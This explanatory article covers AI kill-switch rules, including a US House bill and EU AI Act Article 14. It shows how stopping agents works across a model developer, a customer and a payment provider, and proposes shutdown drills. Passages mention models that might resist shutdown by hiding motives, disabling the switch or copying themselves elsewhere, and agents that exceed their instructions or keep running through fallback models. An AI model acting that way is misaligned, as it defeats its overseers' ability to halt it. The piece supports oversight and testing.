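The European Union has already passed a stop requirement. Article 14 of its 2024 AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including by using a stop button or similar procedure to halt them in a safe state. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, not on its training cost. Maria's invoice agents would probably not qualify. In July 2026, the EU postponed its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

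Article 14 is meant for the people overseeing a particular system, whereas the Kill Switch Act gives the switch to the company that offers the model. The European text also calls for the system to stop in a safe state, since stopping halfway can be dangerous.

### Stopping Maria's agents from three companies

Suppose Maria's company builds its agents on a model that it rents from a large developer, and an outside payment provider uses its own agents to deal with the bank. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks who gets to push the button when AI is part of a company's software, the vendor or the company's own head of IT. Here, three companies each control a part of the system:

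| What has to stop | Model developer | Maria's company | Payment provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Can stop it for everyone or suspend one account | Can stop using it, but other customers still can | Can stop using whichever model its own agents use |
| The running agents | Can cut them off from the model, but cannot end a tool that is already running | Can end its own agents, but not the provider's | Can end its own agents, but not Maria's |
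| The credentials | Can cancel the keys to its model, but not the tokens for payments | Can revoke the tokens that its own server issued | Can refuse the company's tokens and revoke its own |
| The effects | Cannot hold or reverse a payment | Can block payments that have not left its systems | Can hold a queued payment, but cannot undo one that the bank has made |

The developer can stop the most agents at once, but it knows the least about what they are doing. If the secretary ordered it to shut down the model, Maria's agents could no longer use that model to make decisions. The payment already in the provider's queue would still go through, and if the provider's agents used another developer's model, the order would not affect them. Maria's agents might also keep running, because some harnesses switch to a second model when the first is unavailable. The orchestrator would then continue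 with the same tokens and the same false account number.

The developer may also have published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model after the developer shuts down its service. The bill would require the secretary to consider how companies make weights available, but it provides no way to recall downloaded copies.

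Maria's company would have no duty under the bill, because it does not offer the model to anyone else. The provider might have a duty, but only if it sold a service built on such a model and earned at least $500 million from the technology. The bill's only other connection to the rest of the chain is that the developer would have to notify operators and users of an order. Quick notice would help Maria's company revoke its tokens, but the bill would not require the company to revoke them.

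The legal position of the other two companies is unclear. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that MCP and A2A can establish that an agent was technically authorised but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each agent under an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software would check when the agent acts. This would help the provider find out who has the right to withdraw an agent's authority. However, governments would need to set up registries, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

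Blycha and colleagues also argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents may exceed their instructions, so a responsible director could not deploy one without a way to limit and revoke its authority. If courts agree, Maria's company may already need a switch, whatever Congress does. California is suing a developer, OpenAI, in a case filed on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

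For now, the companies could settle much of this by contract. Maria's company could require the provider to hold all queued payments within a minute of an authenticated request, and to report which payments had already gone through.

### Would a legal duty help?

Gross, who works for the security company Portnox, thinks a kill switch comes too late because the agent has already acted by the time anyone uses it. In his view, the real failure was that the agent had more access than anyone intended. He recommends giving each agent its own identity, checking every request and automatically cutting off access when an agent breaks the rules. Portnox sells access controls, but his advice is consistent with most of the evidence on permissions.

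Gross's argument works better against relying on a switch than against having one, and he calls the bill "a reasonable insurance policy". His last recommendation is also a kind of switch, triggered by software instead of a person. Better access control cannot prevent every failure either. Maria's agents had the access they needed, and the payment still went to the wrong account. In the Hugging Face attack, more than a week passed between the first theft of data and the shutdown, so even a late stop could still have prevented a good deal of harm.

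The House bill would require each large company to be able to stop its own systems. It doesn't propose a universal switch, which Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew is "near impossible to implement today" and compared to shutting down the whole internet. He is probably right about that, and the bill is close to his advice to manage the agents you control. His objection applies more to politicians who suggest that the bill would let the government stop any rogue AI.

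Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the separate problem that a model may resist shutdown by hiding its motives, disabling the switch or copying itself elsewhere. On the developer's own servers, the switch should not depend on the model's cooperation, because a model cannot answer requests once the computers running it are off. The developer could not shut down a copy on someone else's computers, however, and Blycha and colleagues warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without a data centre.

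A shutdown can also do harm. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use one model, stopping it could interrupt all of them because of a fault in one customer's agents. The House bill partly addresses this risk by having the secretary weigh the danger to critical infrastructure and consider moving dependent services to a backup. But if the backup is an earlier version of the model, it may have the same weakness, and a backup that takes over automatically could resume the task that someone was trying to stop. A company should therefore let the backup take new tasks but require a person to check any that the shutdown interrupted.

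The best argument for the bill is that companies neglect controls they rarely use. Lieu compares the requirement to crash testing for cars, according to SC Media. OpenAI's experience supports him, since it struggled to shut down every version of its research model after the Hugging Face attack. If a leading developer had this trouble, smaller companies with less money for security are unlikely to do better on their own.

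Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that a mandatory switch could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies would meet the government's standard instead of competing to be safer. This risk is real because companies could comply on paper. The bill would require them to "maintain a technical capability", but it does not explicitly require them to test it. The department would have to verify a shutdown only after ordering one, so a company could discover in an emergency that its switch doesn't work.

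### Switches for sale

Companies can also buy a kill switch. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch that it says can shut down a misbehaving agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the customer's network. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* does not appear to cite any outside test of these claims. In the same article, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objected that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and proving afterwards what it did. In Maria's case, the obvious response would be to stop the agent that made the payment, but the reading agent would go on supplying false account numbers.

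### Telling a whole team to stop

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a test called the stand-down drill. An organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access any systems. It tests the agents while they are working as a team, because the Hugging Face attack showed that agents can do things together that tests of single agents miss. The agents get no access to the organisation's systems until they pass. The article recommends the drill for any organisation that uses agents, especially those in national security and critical infrastructure.

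The two checks correspond to revoking authority and stopping work. At Maria's company, a drill might go like this:

1. The team sets up copies of the payment systems and starts a batch of test invoices. When the order comes, one payment should be waiting for approval, one should be in a tool that is already running, and one should be in the provider's queue.
2. Someone orders all the agents to stop, without warning the people who run them.
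3. The team tries every token that the agents held, at every service that might accept it.
4. The team watches the test bank account for new payments until every token has expired and every scheduled job has come due.

A team can easily end the last step too early. If the provider retries failed payments for 24 hours, a team that watches for only ten minutes could record a pass and not see a payment that goes through the next morning.

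A drill can also succeed only because the agents obeyed the order, in which case the team learns nothing about whether the barriers outside the models work. In some runs, the team should replace the models with scripts that ignore the order and keep trying to pay. Homeland Security Newswire writes of being sure that agents will "obey an order to stop", but a better guide to designing the test is its warning that an instruction is worth little if the agent can still use its tools.

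A pass would be good evidence that the company can stop these agents, in this configuration, at the services that took part. It wouldn't cover an agent missing from the company's list, and a new tool or an update to the harness could make the result out of date. The drill wouldn't test the provider's queue unless the provider took part. Even if a company passes 20 independent drills in a row, its switch could still fail about one time in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level.

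The drill also starts with an order to stop, so it doesn't test whether anyone would give that order. OpenAI's on-call staff did not give one in June 2026. A company could test this by sending staff an ambiguous alert, without telling them it is an exercise, and timing how long they take to stop the agents.
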